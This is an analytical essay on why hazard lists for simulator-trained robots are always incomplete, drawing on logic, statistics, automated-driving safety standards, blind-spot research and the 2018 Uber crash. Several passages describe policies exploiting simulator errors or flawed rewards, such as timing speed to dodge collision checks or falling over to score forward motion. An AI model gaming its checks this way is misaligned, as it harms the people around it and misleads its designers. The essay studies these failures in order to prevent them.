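Designers can add a penalty for blocking the fire exit once somebody complains about it, and they can do the same after every later complaint. They can't list every hazard before the first robot leaves the simulator, though that would be better. Logicians, statisticians, vehicle engineers and AI researchers have each given a different reason why they can't, and some of these reasons support stronger conclusions than others.

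### Oars, leaks and sea monsters

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, wanted computers to reason from common-sense facts written as logical sentences, but he found that even simple facts were hard to state completely. In *Circumscription* (1980), he gives the example of the rule that a rowboat will get you across a river. The rule holds only if the boat has oars and rowlocks, none of them is broken, and they fit each other. Even if we add conditions until the rule is almost impossible to apply, somebody will still think of another. Nobody can list everything that must be true for an action to have its usual result, which McCarthy called the *qualification problem*.

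McCarthy illustrates the problem by imagining that you pose a puzzle to a dunce. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two. The dunce suggests walking to a bridge, and when you rule out bridges, he proposes a helicopter. When you finally tell him the solution, he objects that the boat might leak or that a sea monster might swallow it.

The warehouse has the same problem. Its designers assume that a robot which brakes half a metre before a crossing will stop in time. That is true unless there is oil on the floor, the load shifts forward, or packing film has wound around a wheel. Each of these exceptions is a hazard, and the simulator contains only the hazards that somebody thought of.

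Ginsberg and Smith, in *Reasoning About Action II*, use another of McCarthy's examples, a car that won't start because there is a potato in its tailpipe. They separate three difficulties: the available language may have no way to express a condition, there may be too many conditions to write down, and checking them all before every action may take too long. They offer a remedy for the second and third difficulties but set aside conditions that the language can't express. Those conditions are the most troublesome for a simulator. A simulator whose software has no liquids, for example, can't include an oil spill.

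The *ramification problem* is the difficulty of listing all of an action's effects, rather than its conditions. Ginsberg and Smith describe a room with two ventilation ducts in the floor and a plant standing on one of them. If a robot moves a chest onto the other duct, the room becomes stuffy, but few people would mention air quality when listing the effects of moving a chest. In *Ramification and Causality*, Thielscher (1997) gives an example in which someone switches off a light, somebody runs into a chair in the dark, the chair falls into a television set, and the set implodes and triggers the fire alarm. He also shows that if one switch belongs to n circuits, each of which also has its own switch and bulb, listing every outcome of flipping the shared switch takes 2ⁿ⁺¹ rules. For twenty circuits, that is about 2.1 million rules.

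A physics simulator avoids much of this work because programmers specify the mechanics and the simulator calculates the effects, such as a pushed storage rack toppling onto its neighbour. Thielscher's own solution is similar, since he writes down single causal links and chains them automatically. But a simulator can only chain the links it has, so a simulated room never becomes stuffy if nobody modelled ventilation.

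In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) cite both problems as reasons why simulators and other models leave out relevant details. In one of their examples, an automated car yields to pedestrians and obeys the traffic rules, but drives through a puddle at full speed, which is optimal if only travel time counts, and soaks the people beside the road.

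These arguments show that a list can always grow, but not that the missing entries matter much. People cross rivers in rowboats every day without checking for sea monsters. McCarthy's remedy, *circumscription*, formalizes what they do. They assume that only obstacles that follow from the known facts will prevent the crossing, and they withdraw the assumption if a new fact turns up. McCarthy considered this a fair rule in a puzzle, but only a hypothesis at a real river. Training in a simulator relies on the same assumption, that nothing goes wrong except what the simulator contains, but a fixed policy has no step for withdrawing it.

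McCarthy also doubted that probabilities would help, because people don't assign a probability to a sea monster before they have thought of one. That is true of any particular hazard, but statisticians can estimate the total probability of everything not yet seen without naming any of it.

### Counting scenarios

Suppose the designers describe every situation in the warehouse by 20 factors, such as the lighting, the load and the number of people nearby, and allow each factor 5 values. This gives 5²⁰ combinations, or about 9.5 × 10¹³. A simulator that ran a thousand combinations per second would take about 3,000 years to run them all.

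Many hazards need only two or three factors to coincide, so finding them doesn't require testing every combination of all the factors. Oil on the floor, for example, is dangerous when the robot is moving fast, whatever the lighting. Twenty factors with five values each form 190 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, for a total of 4,750. A single scenario covers 190 of these combinations, one for each pair, and fewer than a hundred well-chosen scenarios are enough to cover them all.

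In other ways the number makes the task look too easy. Speed is continuous, so the danger may lie in a narrow range between two of the five values. It may also depend on a twenty-first factor that isn't on the list. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, observe that it is always possible to find a new type of scenario in real traffic. Even a team that has run every scenario in its catalogue doesn't know how often the robot will have an accident, because the catalogue doesn't include how often each situation occurs.

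### What a clean record proves

If a robot has a chance p of an accident on each trip, and the trips are independent, its chance of completing n trips without an accident is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because (1 − 3/n)ⁿ is close to e⁻³, which is 0.0498. By what statisticians call the *rule of three*, one can therefore be 95% confident after n trials without an event that the rate is below about 3/n. Three thousand deliveries without an accident are enough to claim, at that confidence, a rate below about one accident per thousand, but not a lower one.

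Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, apply similar arithmetic to road traffic. The three worked at Mobileye, which develops driving systems. They put the chance of a fatal accident at one in a million per hour of human driving, and assume that society will want machines to be a thousand times safer. At 30 miles per hour, that means going from one fatal accident per 30 million miles to one per 30 billion.

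Even those distances are too short. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a system with accident rate p has at least a 13.5% chance of completing 1/p trials without an accident, and for small p the chance is about 37%. So a car as dangerous as a human driver would have more than a one-in-three chance of driving 30 million miles without a fatal accident. The rule of three triples both distances, to 90 million and 90 billion miles. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that any change to the planning software restarts the count.

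Simulators can cover such distances. The GIGAFLOW simulator generates 7.2 million kilometres of driving per hour, so it would cover 90 billion miles in about 2.3 years. But the rule applies only if the trials resemble the conditions in which the vehicle will work, so simulated miles give an upper limit only for the accident rate in the simulator.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

I. J. Good and Alan Turing devised a way to estimate the probability that the next observation will be of a new type. As *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2011) explains, the estimate is the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. If a company has logged 10,000 hazard encounters and 120 of them were of types that appear only once in the log, the probability that the next encounter will be of a new type is about 1.2%.

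This works because an encounter removed at random from the log has a 1.2% chance of being one of the 120, the only ones unlike any of the other 9,999. The calculation is therefore exact for a log one entry shorter. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the bias falls in proportion to 1/n, which makes it negligible here.

Even if only 1.2% of hazard encounters are of types that nobody has recorded, a large fleet can have them every day. A fleet that makes 10,000 trips a day and meets a hazard on one trip in fifty has 200 encounters a day, and two or three of them are of unrecorded types.

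The method's weakness is that its estimate depends on how the analyst defines a "type". The vehicle-safety engineer Philip Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, asks whether a child in a yellow raincoat and red boots, surrounded by reflected red lights, is an edge case for a robotaxi. The child adds one to the number of one-off types if the analyst records the clothes and the lighting, but nothing if the analyst records only a pedestrian. The estimate can therefore range from 0%, if the types are broad enough, to 100%, if they are narrow enough. Ideally, a type would group encounters that the policy handles equally well, but nobody knows in advance which those are.

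In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) show how much the choice of categories matters. They used motion-sensor recordings of two people, cut into about 1,500 five-second windows. Sorting the windows by activity gave 14 types, adding the sensor's tilt gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. When they divided wearable-sensor data still more finely, about 95% of the probability belonged to types with fewer than five recorded examples.

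They found the same 95% in 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis, and concluded that the method works across unrelated fields. I think the match is weaker evidence than they do, because any small sample spread over enough categories will leave most of them with few cases. They also used recorded frequencies as probabilities, so any type that never appeared got a probability of zero. Their 95% therefore measures the share of the data that belongs to rare types, not the chance of meeting a new type.

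Such estimates are harder to apply to automated driving. *ADS residual risk* (2021), a blog post by the automated-vehicle testing company Foretellix, examines a related technique called STADS. Software testers use it to estimate how many security flaws remain undiscovered after a program has fed their software many generated inputs. According to the post, the technique falls far short of what driving needs. STADS estimates how many flaws the current test set-up would find if it ran forever, whereas a driving company needs to know how often each flaw will show up on the road. The estimate also leaves out any flaw that no simulated scenario can trigger.

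### Many rare hazards or a few common ones

In slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) compares two imaginary test programmes. In both, the vehicle drives a billion miles and meets an unsafe surprise once per million miles. The programmes differ only in how many kinds of surprise exist. The table's row for kinds seen exactly once is calculated from his figures, assuming that surprises occur independently.

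| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Miles between encounters with a given kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Surprises during the test | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Share of kinds seen | nearly all | about 1% |
| Kinds seen exactly once | almost none | about 990 |
| Miles between surprises after fixing every kind seen | with luck, no surprises left | 1.01 million |

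If there are 100 kinds of hazard, engineers see each one about ten times and can fix them all, but if there are 100,000, they fix about a thousand and the vehicle is 1% safer. Statisticians call a distribution with so much of its probability in rare events *heavy-tailed*. If warehouse hazards were like this, a designer who added a penalty after every incident would hardly change the accident rate, even after years of work.

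Both programmes have the same total number of surprises, so engineers need the Good–Turing estimate to tell which world they are in. It is close to 0% in the first case and about 99% in the second. This seems to me the best use of the estimate in driving, even if the exact percentage depends on how the engineers define a kind of surprise.

Koopman made up these numbers to explain the idea, and the next slide has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns only that a heavy tail *could* defeat a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, go further and call the rarity of safety-critical events the root cause of the safety problem in automated driving. A warehouse is simpler than a city, so its tail may well be lighter, but a company would have to keep a log of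 hazard types to find out.

### A simulator tested with a different policy

Engineers can compare a simulator with reality by running the same policy in both, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that a close match for one policy is little evidence of a match for another. Suppose a driving policy π has an accident with probability p in the real world and p̂ in the simulator, and engineers have shown that the two differ by less than 10⁻⁹, an extremely small error. They then replace π with a new policy π′. With probability 10⁻⁸, π′ does something odd that confuses human drivers and leads to an accident.

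The old policy never did this, so the comparison couldn't show that simulated drivers don't get confused. The simulator can therefore miss all the new accidents. Its error for π′ is then about 10⁻⁸, ten times the tolerance, although its result for π is still correct. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that validating a simulator is as hard as validating the driving policy.

Training makes the problem worse because it produces a new policy at every update and favours those that score well in the simulator. If a simulator error makes a dangerous shortcut look safe, the policy will tend to learn it. An error that makes a safe route look dangerous does little harm, because the policy will avoid that route. Training therefore tends to produce policies that exploit errors that raise their scores, as when a simulated Khepera robot circled its arena on perfect ninety-degree turns.

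The argument proves that such a failure is possible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also call it "even rather likely", but they offer no measurements and were arguing for their own alternative, a set of formal driving rules. The likelihood depends on which part of the simulator is involved. Tyre grip obeys the same physics whichever policy is driving, and engineers can measure it across the whole range of speeds. Other people's reactions, however, depend on what the vehicle does, and there are no recorded reactions to behaviour that no driver has ever tried.

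Which hazards belong on the list also depends on the policy. Saisubramanian and colleagues report that automated cars in Boston, programmed not to run into obstacles, stopped in front of seagulls standing in the street. A human driver would edge forward until the birds moved, so someone compiling hazards from human driving would have had little reason to list seagulls. Developers added this manoeuvre only after the cars got stuck.

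### What optimization does to anything left out

Optimization sometimes pushes the policy towards a missing hazard, which the previous arguments treat as something the policy may or may not run into. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a theorem about when this happens. They describe the world by L attributes, all of which a person wants more of. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. A robot receives a *proxy reward*, which is the reward the designer wrote down as opposed to what the designer wanted. The proxy reward depends on fewer than L of the attributes.

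Their example is a system that recommends posts to a website's users. Its owner values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the total value is the sum of the four. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the four numbers can't add up to more than 100. The proxy reward counts only revenue and engagement quality.

Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total value of 16. As the system increases revenue and engagement, it takes attention away from diversity and well-being. The total rises at first and reaches its maximum of 20 when all four attributes are at 5. But the proxy, which is the sum of revenue and engagement, is then only 10 and can still rise. It goes from 2 at the start to a maximum of 14.1, when revenue and engagement are each about 7.07 and diversity and well-being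 are at 0. The total value is then also 14.1, so the owner is worse off than before the system started.

In this example, the loss stops there. The theorem is about losses without a limit, and it needs stronger conditions:

- The person's utility rises with every attribute, and so does the use of resources.
- For any level of utility, the feasible states that reach it form a *compact* set, which means that the set includes its own boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Loosely, any change that goes far enough is either impossible or bad.
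- An attribute missing from the proxy can fall far enough before it reaches its minimum.
- The robot keeps pushing a fixed proxy towards the highest value it can have.

Under these conditions, the person's utility ends up below any given level, provided the missing attribute can fall far enough. This holds regardless of which attributes the designer left out or which algorithm the robot uses.

The proof starts with any level of utility that would still be acceptable. Compactness guarantees that one of the feasible states reaching that level has the highest proxy reward among them. In that state, the robot can give up a little of an attribute the proxy omits and use the freed resources to increase one it includes. This raises the proxy reward, so the highest proxy reward of all must lie outside the acceptable states, and a robot that keeps approaching it must eventually leave them. Zhuang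 and Hadfield-Menell also prove that compactness is necessary. Without it, a robot can push at least one incomplete proxy to its maximum while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

The theorem concerns trade-offs over limited resources, so it fits the fire exit well, where the robot saves time by using scarce floor space. It doesn't apply to the raised forks or the oil, because its model contains no chance events and can't be used to estimate how often a robot will have a rare accident.

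A robot that drives slowly and stays a metre away from everything loses time on each delivery. This caution protects it from hazards nobody listed, but the robot earns no reward for that protection. A policy trained for speed will probably be only as cautious as the listed penalties require. This goes beyond what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved, but the incentive is the same as in their result.

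### The case for an incomplete list

A robot with an incomplete list of hazards may still be safe. Human drivers have never had a complete list either. They learn some rules, practise for a while, and have a fatal accident about once in a million hours of driving, if the figure from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues is right. Designers can also reduce the effect of hazards missing from the list.

One way to cover hazards that nobody listed is to use broad categories. A penalty for any collision covers forklifts, ladders, fallen bins and objects that don't exist yet. Ginsberg and Smith do the same in logic. For n blocks on a table, a list of everything that prevents a block from moving to an occupied place has roughly n² entries. They replace it with a single constraint, that two objects can't be in the same place. Similarly, the rule that an engine can't run with a blocked exhaust applies whether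 the blockage is a potato, mud or snow.

Designers can also restrict where and how the robot works. Suppose the company keeps people out of the robots' aisles and limits the robots to half a metre per second. The earlier robot needed 1.36 metres to stop on oil from two metres per second. At the new speed it needs less than 9 centimetres, so it stops well before the crossing even if the designers never considered oil. If fences and inspections reduce the 20 factors to 8 with 3 values each, only 6,561 combinations remain, few enough for a simulator to run them all.

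Policies also generalize, so one that has steered around thousands of randomly shaped obstacles has probably learned to avoid anything its scanner detects, including shapes that weren't in the simulator. The policy trained in GIGAFLOW could drive in three public benchmarks that other teams had built. If speed limits are enough for slippery floors, a collision penalty for solid objects and generalization for unfamiliar shapes, the designers may not need to list many other hazards.

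### How ISO 21448 treats unknown hazards

The car industry has turned part of this reply into a standard. ISO 21448, on the *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), covers hazards that arise from a system's limits or from foreseeable misuse, even when nothing is broken. Another standard, ISO 26262, covers hardware failures and software bugs.

*Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) explains that the standard sorts scenarios by whether the developers know of them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. The aim is to leave as few unknown, hazardous scenarios as possible. The standard also has developers define an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the system should work, such as types of road and weather.

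*STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) describes the process step by step. Developers set criteria for acceptable risk, then look for weaknesses in the system and for *triggering conditions*, the circumstances that turn a weakness into dangerous behaviour. They test the known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones. If the risk is too high at any step, they modify the system. Otherwise they evaluate the remaining risk and may release the vehicle. After release, they monitor it in operation and feed what they discover back into the process.

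So ISO 21448 requires developers to show "with sufficient confidence" that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets their criteria, according to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024). It doesn't require a complete list. Developers can search for unknown scenarios by varying the parameters of known ones, systematically or at random. Before release, they must also plan the monitoring, and they may have to reconsider the risk if they uncover a new hazard or traffic regulations change. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* counts 16 suggested methods for evaluating the remaining risk, but notes that the standard gives no figures for how many hazardous scenarios there are or how probable they are.

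### Where the reply stops working

A broad category covers many causes, but a simulated robot learns only from those that occur in the simulator. A harm that involves no contact, such as the soaked pedestrians or the blocked exit, needs a separate category. Ginsberg and Smith found another gap in their constraints. The rule about blocked exhausts doesn't determine whether the potato stops the engine or the engine blows out the potato, and in a warehouse, which of two such outcomes occurs could determine whether someone is injured.

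A restriction works only if someone can tell whether it holds. The speed limit is easy to enforce because the robot measures its own speed. A rule that robots may drive only on dry floors requires a sensor or a person to check the floor. Designers can also depend on a restriction without realizing it. A robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea sucked in the hair of a woman who was sleeping on the floor. Its designers had presumably assumed that people sleep in beds, without writing that assumption down. According to Saisubramanian and colleagues, the problem emerged only once the product was in use in Asia.

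Generalization is the hardest part of the reply to assess. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues report no experiment on it, but they call arguments from it "weak at best" because developers may fit a system to its test scenarios. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) describe a related trap, the *pesticide paradox*. Engineers who debug a system until it passes a fixed set of simulations remove the bugs that those simulations can reveal, but slightly different bugs may remain. New test scenarios help if they aren't only variations on the same parameters. However well a policy generalizes, it can't respond to forks that its scanner doesn't detect.

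The ISO 21448 process has trouble when triggering conditions are heavy-tailed. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that finding enough of the unknown conditions to reach high confidence may then cost more than any company can afford, even if all the evidence about known hazards looks good. In that case, the developers would have to keep the vehicle off the road, restrict it further, or release it without the confidence that the standard requires.

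Monitoring after release helps with hazards that occur often and do little damage at first. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give some theoretical support for this. They show that a person who keeps updating an incomplete proxy can be sure of improvement if the robot wastes no resources and doesn't change the world faster than the person can react. A collision with a worker happens too fast for the person to react. Monitoring also detects only what somebody records, so if the company doesn't log where its robots stand, a blocked exit may go unnoticed until a fire inspection.

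## What a trained agent does when it meets an unmodelled hazard

Suppose the warehouse robot starts work with a policy trained in a simulator that had no raised forks, no oil and no penalty for blocking the fire exit. The policy produces an action for any set of sensor readings, even if nobody simulated the situation behind them. Unless the designers have added a way to stop and ask for help, the robot will take one of its ordinary driving actions. Its later behaviour and how often it causes harm depend largely on which part of the simulator omits the hazard.

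### Two situations with the same readings

The warehouse robot's scanner can't detect a forklift's raised forks. Suppose the designers add such forks to the simulator, with a penalty of 100 for hitting them, but leave the scanner where it is. Each step costs 1, and the aisle saves the robot 6 steps. If forks block the aisle on a fraction q of trips, driving through is better than going round by

6 − 100q

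The policy will therefore use the aisle whenever q is below 0.06. If forks block the aisle on one trip in a hundred, the best policy available to this robot hits them on each of those trips, and longer training only brings the robot closer to that policy. Raising the penalty to 1,000 would keep the robot out of the aisle even on the 99 trips in 100 when the way is clear. A second scanner at fork height would let the robot go round only when forks block the aisle.

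Memory can sometimes substitute for a second scanner. If the robot detected a forklift turning into the aisle ten seconds ago but its current readings show a clear path, only a policy that keeps track of earlier readings could wait because of the forklift.

*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) describes a car trained to turn and stop in a simulator that contains no ambulances or fire engines. When an ambulance approaches on a real road, the car confidently keeps driving instead of pulling over, because its representation of the road is the same with and without the ambulance.

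They define a *blind spot* formally. Let s_sim be a state as the agent represents it, and π_sim(s_sim) the act that the simulator-trained policy chooses there. Many real states s_real can map to the same s_sim. An overseer who can tell the real states apart judges acts with a function A(s_real, a), which equals 1 if act a is unacceptable in s_real and 0 if it is acceptable. Then s_sim is a blind spot if

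A(s_real, π_sim(s_sim)) = 1 for at least one s_real that maps to s_sim

By this definition, a blind spot depends on the policy as well as the sensors. Neither a policy that drives through the clear-looking aisle nor one that always goes around it can detect the forks, but the aisle is a blind spot only for the first. The definition doesn't depend on how often the hazard occurs, so one ambulance in a million otherwise identical situations is enough to create a blind spot.

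### Why safe labels never clear a state

Ramakrishnan and colleagues wanted an agent to learn where its blind spots are, so that it could ask for help there. The agent learned from a limited number of labels, each recording whether its action was acceptable in one real situation.

A state is a blind spot if the agent's act is unacceptable in any of the situations that look like that state to the agent. One "unacceptable" label is therefore enough to prove a blind spot, but no number of "acceptable" labels can rule one out. Suppose an ambulance is present in one of every thousand situations that look to the car like an open road. An overseer who checks 500 of these situations at random has a 61% chance of finding the car's act acceptable every time. By the rule of three, 500 "acceptable" labels show with 95% confidence only that the act is unacceptable in fewer than 0.6% of such situations.

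Labels from demonstrations contain a different error. The overseer performs the task, and the agent records where it would have acted differently. But both actions can be acceptable, such as passing an obstacle on the left or right, so the agent may mark safe states as dangerous.

To deal with these errors, Ramakrishnan and colleagues used the Dawid–Skene algorithm to estimate how reliable the labels were and each state's probable true label. They then trained a classifier to predict blind spots in states that the overseer had never labelled. Because blind spots can be rare, a classifier that marked every state as safe would usually be right, so they repeated the dangerous examples during training and then set the classifier's threshold so that it flagged a realistic share of states.

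The predictions assume that blind spots correlate with something the agent can observe. A car with no category for ambulances may still detect a vehicle's size or colour. In the warehouse, raised forks might be most common in aisles near the loading dock, and the robot knows its position. If raised forks were equally likely in every aisle, the classifier would have no basis for predicting the blind spot.

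### Catcher and FlappyBird

The researchers tested the method on two simple computer games. In each, the agent trained on one version, and an altered version represented the real world.

In Catcher, the agent moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen while a fruit falls straight down. The agent observes only the paddle's horizontal position, x_p, the fruit's horizontal position, x_f, and the fruit's height. In the training version, the reward is W − |x_p − x_f|, where W is the screen width, so the agent learns to move under the fruit. In the altered version, some of the fruit on the right side is bad. The reward for bad fruit is |x_p − x_f|, which grows with distance, and being directly underneath brings a penalty of 100. The agent can't observe which kind of fruit is falling, so it moves under the bad fruit too.

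In FlappyBird, the agent steers a bird through the gap between an upper and a lower pipe. It observes the heights of the pipes and the bird, the bird's velocity and the distance to the pipes. In the training version, the agent receives 10 for passing a pipe, −10 for a crash and 0.1 for flying high. In the altered version, some pipes are copper and are described as letting heavy wind through. Near those pipes, the agent receives 0.1 for flying low and −100 for flying high, but it can't observe what a pipe is made of.

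The overseer was a program that had learned the altered game. A strict version accepted only the best action in each state. In FlappyBird, a lenient version rejected only the worst 30% of possible mistakes. The agent learned from demonstrations alone, from demonstrations followed by a review of each action it would have done differently, or from corrections, in which it played and the overseer interrupted any unacceptable action. It then played the altered game, and whenever the classifier predicted a blind spot, it asked the overseer what to do. The table gives the results for FlappyBird.

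| When the agent asked for help | Strict: reward | Strict: how often it asked | Lenient: reward | Lenient: how often it asked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always | 12.69 | 100% | 12.66 | 100% |
| Never | −318.77 | 0% | −316.17 | 0% |
| Learned from demonstrations | −197.84 | 20% | −186.46 | 23% |
| Learned from reviewed demonstrations | −151.15 | 25% | −373.46 | 5% |
| Learned from corrections | −147.21 | 21% | −125.44 | 14% |

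With the lenient overseer, the agent that learned from corrections closed 58% of the gap in score between never asking and always asking, and it asked in only 14% of cases. That is a good result for so few requests, but the agent still scored 138 points below the one that always asked, a shortfall larger than the penalty for flying high near a copper pipe. Ramakrishnan and colleagues set the classifier to treat unnecessary requests and missed dangers as equally bad, and they note that a designer could make the agent ask more often where errors are serious.

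Reviewed demonstrations gave the worst result in the table, although they should contain more accurate information than plain ones. The overseer flew low from the start, but the review found the agent's different actions in those early states acceptable. The agent therefore didn't ask for help there and flew high. The table has no margins of error, so the difference between −373 and −316 may be due to chance, but the reviewed demonstrations clearly didn't help.

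The same thing happened in Catcher. An expert player stays away from bad fruit, so its demonstrations contain no labels for the states next to the fruit, which is where the simulator-trained agent goes. Corrections come from the agent's own play, so they cover those states. A classifier's F1 score is 1 when it flags every blind spot and nothing else. On states absent from the feedback, with a lenient overseer, classifiers trained on corrections scored 0.52, compared with 0.27 for plain demonstrations and 0.15 for reviewed demonstrations. A safe expert's record is therefore a poor guide to where an unsafe policy will get into trouble, and a list of hazards compiled from recordings of good human drivers may miss hazards for the same reason.

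Both worlds were toy games, with states of three and five numbers and a single hidden feature. The overseer could always detect that feature, and it answered every request at once. The hazard was frequent enough to ruin the score of an agent that never asked the overseer. The study shows that an agent can learn from outside feedback where its representation fails, but only once an overseer has noticed some of the failures. It doesn't indicate how many labels an agent would need in a warehouse or a city.

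### Acting on the wrong physics

If the simulator's dynamics leave out a hazard, the agent may see the worker at the crossing clearly and still hit her. A policy trained by reinforcement learning doesn't have to predict its stopping distance explicitly. Training reinforces actions that led to reward in the simulator, so the policy's choices reflect the simulator's physics.

The robot approaches a crossing at two metres per second and brakes half a metre before it. If it slowed to one metre per second for the last three metres, it would stop within 34 centimetres even on oil, but it would take 1.5 seconds longer. The designers penalise time at 0.01 per tenth of a second, so slowing down would add a penalty of 0.15. Because the simulated floor is always dry, slowing down has no benefit in training, and the policy learns not to do it.

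Suppose the real floor has oil on one approach in a hundred and, independently, a worker is in the way on one approach in five. The fast approach then has an expected penalty of 0.01 × 0.2 × 100 = 0.2, which is more than the 0.15 it saves. The collision penalty of 100 would have been high enough to make slowing down worthwhile if the simulator had included the oil.

The wrong physics can also cause the policy to make mistakes after the slide has begun. When the wheels lock on oil, the wheel sensors read zero while the robot is still moving. If simulated wheels never slip, a reading of zero always means that the robot has stopped, so the policy may begin its usual next action, such as turning. The turn puts the robot in a position it never occupied in training, where its next action is even less reliable.

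Many errors in the dynamics do no such damage. A robot that measures its speed many times a second can brake a little harder when a heavy load makes it slow down less than expected. Errors do damage when they are too large to correct in the time available or when, as with locked wheels, they also corrupt the measurement.

### Hazards the agent has no reason to avoid

When only the penalty is missing, the agent goes through the hazard whenever doing so saves any time. Under the designers' rewards, parking in front of the fire exit is the better choice even if it saves only a tenth of a second. The robot can block the exit on every busy shift, whereas an accident on oil requires oil and a worker at the same moment.

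Saisubramanian and colleagues call such outcomes *negative side effects*, which they define as undesired effects of an agent's actions that occur in addition to the intended ones. Their examples include the car that soaks pedestrians by driving through puddles at full speed, and a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house. Saisubramanian and colleagues classify side effects by seven properties, which the table applies to these two cases. They judge the soaking significant but not critical, and unavoidable if every road to the destination has puddles. The other entries in the table are inferences from the descriptions.

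| Property | Possible values | Car and puddle | Vacuum cleaner and faeces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severity | Mild to safety-critical | Significant, not critical | Significant, not critical |
| Reversibility | Reversible or irreversible | Reversible, since clothes dry | Reversible, but a person has to clean up |
| Avoidability | Avoidable or unavoidable | Avoidable unless every route has puddles | Avoidable with a suitable sensor |
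| Frequency | Common or rare | Common in wet weather | Rare overall, more common in homes with pets |
| Stochasticity | Deterministic or probabilistic | Deterministic if someone is close enough | Deterministic once the robot reaches the mess |
| Observability | Full, partial or unobserved | Partial, if the car detects people but not wet clothes | Probably unobserved |
| Exclusivity | Prevents the task or not | Doesn't prevent it | The cycle finishes, but the floor is dirtier |

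Exclusivity, meaning whether a side effect stops the agent from finishing its task, matters most for the list of hazards. Designers notice a side effect that stops the agent as soon as they check whether the task gets done. Saisubramanian and colleagues consider side effects that leave the task unharmed harder to identify at design time. The vacuum cleaner falls in between, because anyone who looks at the floor can see its failure, but checking only that the robot completed its cycle would miss it.

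Better sensors wouldn't necessarily help. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that a robot may observe a scratch it has made on a wall but have no information that scratches are undesirable. They also argue that moderate side effects are more frequent and more often overlooked because developers test carefully for catastrophes before release. However, their example of a safety-critical side effect, an automated vehicle that fails to detect a construction worker's hand gestures, suggests that severe ones also get through testing.

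### When a simulator error pays

A simulator error can also lead the policy towards a hazard. Suppose the simulator detects collisions by checking 20 times a second whether the robot overlaps anything. At two metres per second, the robot moves 10 centimetres between checks. On a tight turn round a storage rack, one corner of the robot overlaps the rack for 6 centimetres of travel. If the timing is random, the checks miss the overlap on 40% of turns. If the policy learns to adjust the robot's speed so that the overlap always falls between two checks, it never receives the penalty. In the real warehouse, the robot hits the rack every time it makes that turn.

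In one documented case, a network that relied on exact ninety-degree turns in the simulator ran into things when it controlled a real Khepera robot. The researchers evolved the network instead of training it with reinforcement learning, but both methods keep whatever scores well in the simulator.

Exploitation can make the hazard cause harm more often. If the tight turn lies on one route in fifty and the policy chooses each route equally often, the robot hits the rack on 2% of trips. If the turn saves time and the simulator doesn't model the collision, training can produce a policy that takes that route on every trip.

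Another well-known case looks similar but was caused by a flawed reward rather than a simulator error. Lehman recounts that Karl Sims rewarded simulated creatures for moving forward, hoping they would evolve ways to walk. Instead he got tall, rigid bodies that moved forward by falling over or somersaulting. A tall body really does travel some distance when it falls, so a more accurate simulator would have produced the same creatures. A test on real hardware can expose an exploited simulator error because the behaviour stops working, but a creature that exploits a reward keeps scoring well in reality, so someone has to notice that it isn't walking.

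### A pedestrian outside a crosswalk

The best-documented encounters with unanticipated hazards involve automated cars on public roads. These cases are direct evidence of what happens when a design leaves something out, but weaker evidence about reinforcement learning, because none of the accounts below traces the failure to a policy trained that way. A designer's rule or a prediction model can have the same gaps.

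On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) and found that the system's design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

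The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as one. It labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, switched several times between the two, and later labelled her a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the system discarded the record of her earlier movement. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane would travel along that lane. As a result, it didn't detect an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact.

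The system then suppressed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do after detecting an emergency, to prevent violent braking at false alarms. If it couldn't avoid the collision within its braking limits after that second, it was designed to sound an alert and slow down gradually. The vehicle hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour. It had first detected her from roughly 110 metres away, and within its braking limits it needed a little over 40 metres to stop from its cruising speed.

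The NTSB gave the probable cause as the human operator's failure to monitor the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor. According to the NTSB, the system based its driving decisions on object labels, assigned goals and fixed braking limits. This differs from a policy learned by trial and error, but the failure still resembles a blind spot, because the system represented a woman crossing the road as a bicycle travelling along it and responded accordingly.

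### A pedestrian thrown into the lane

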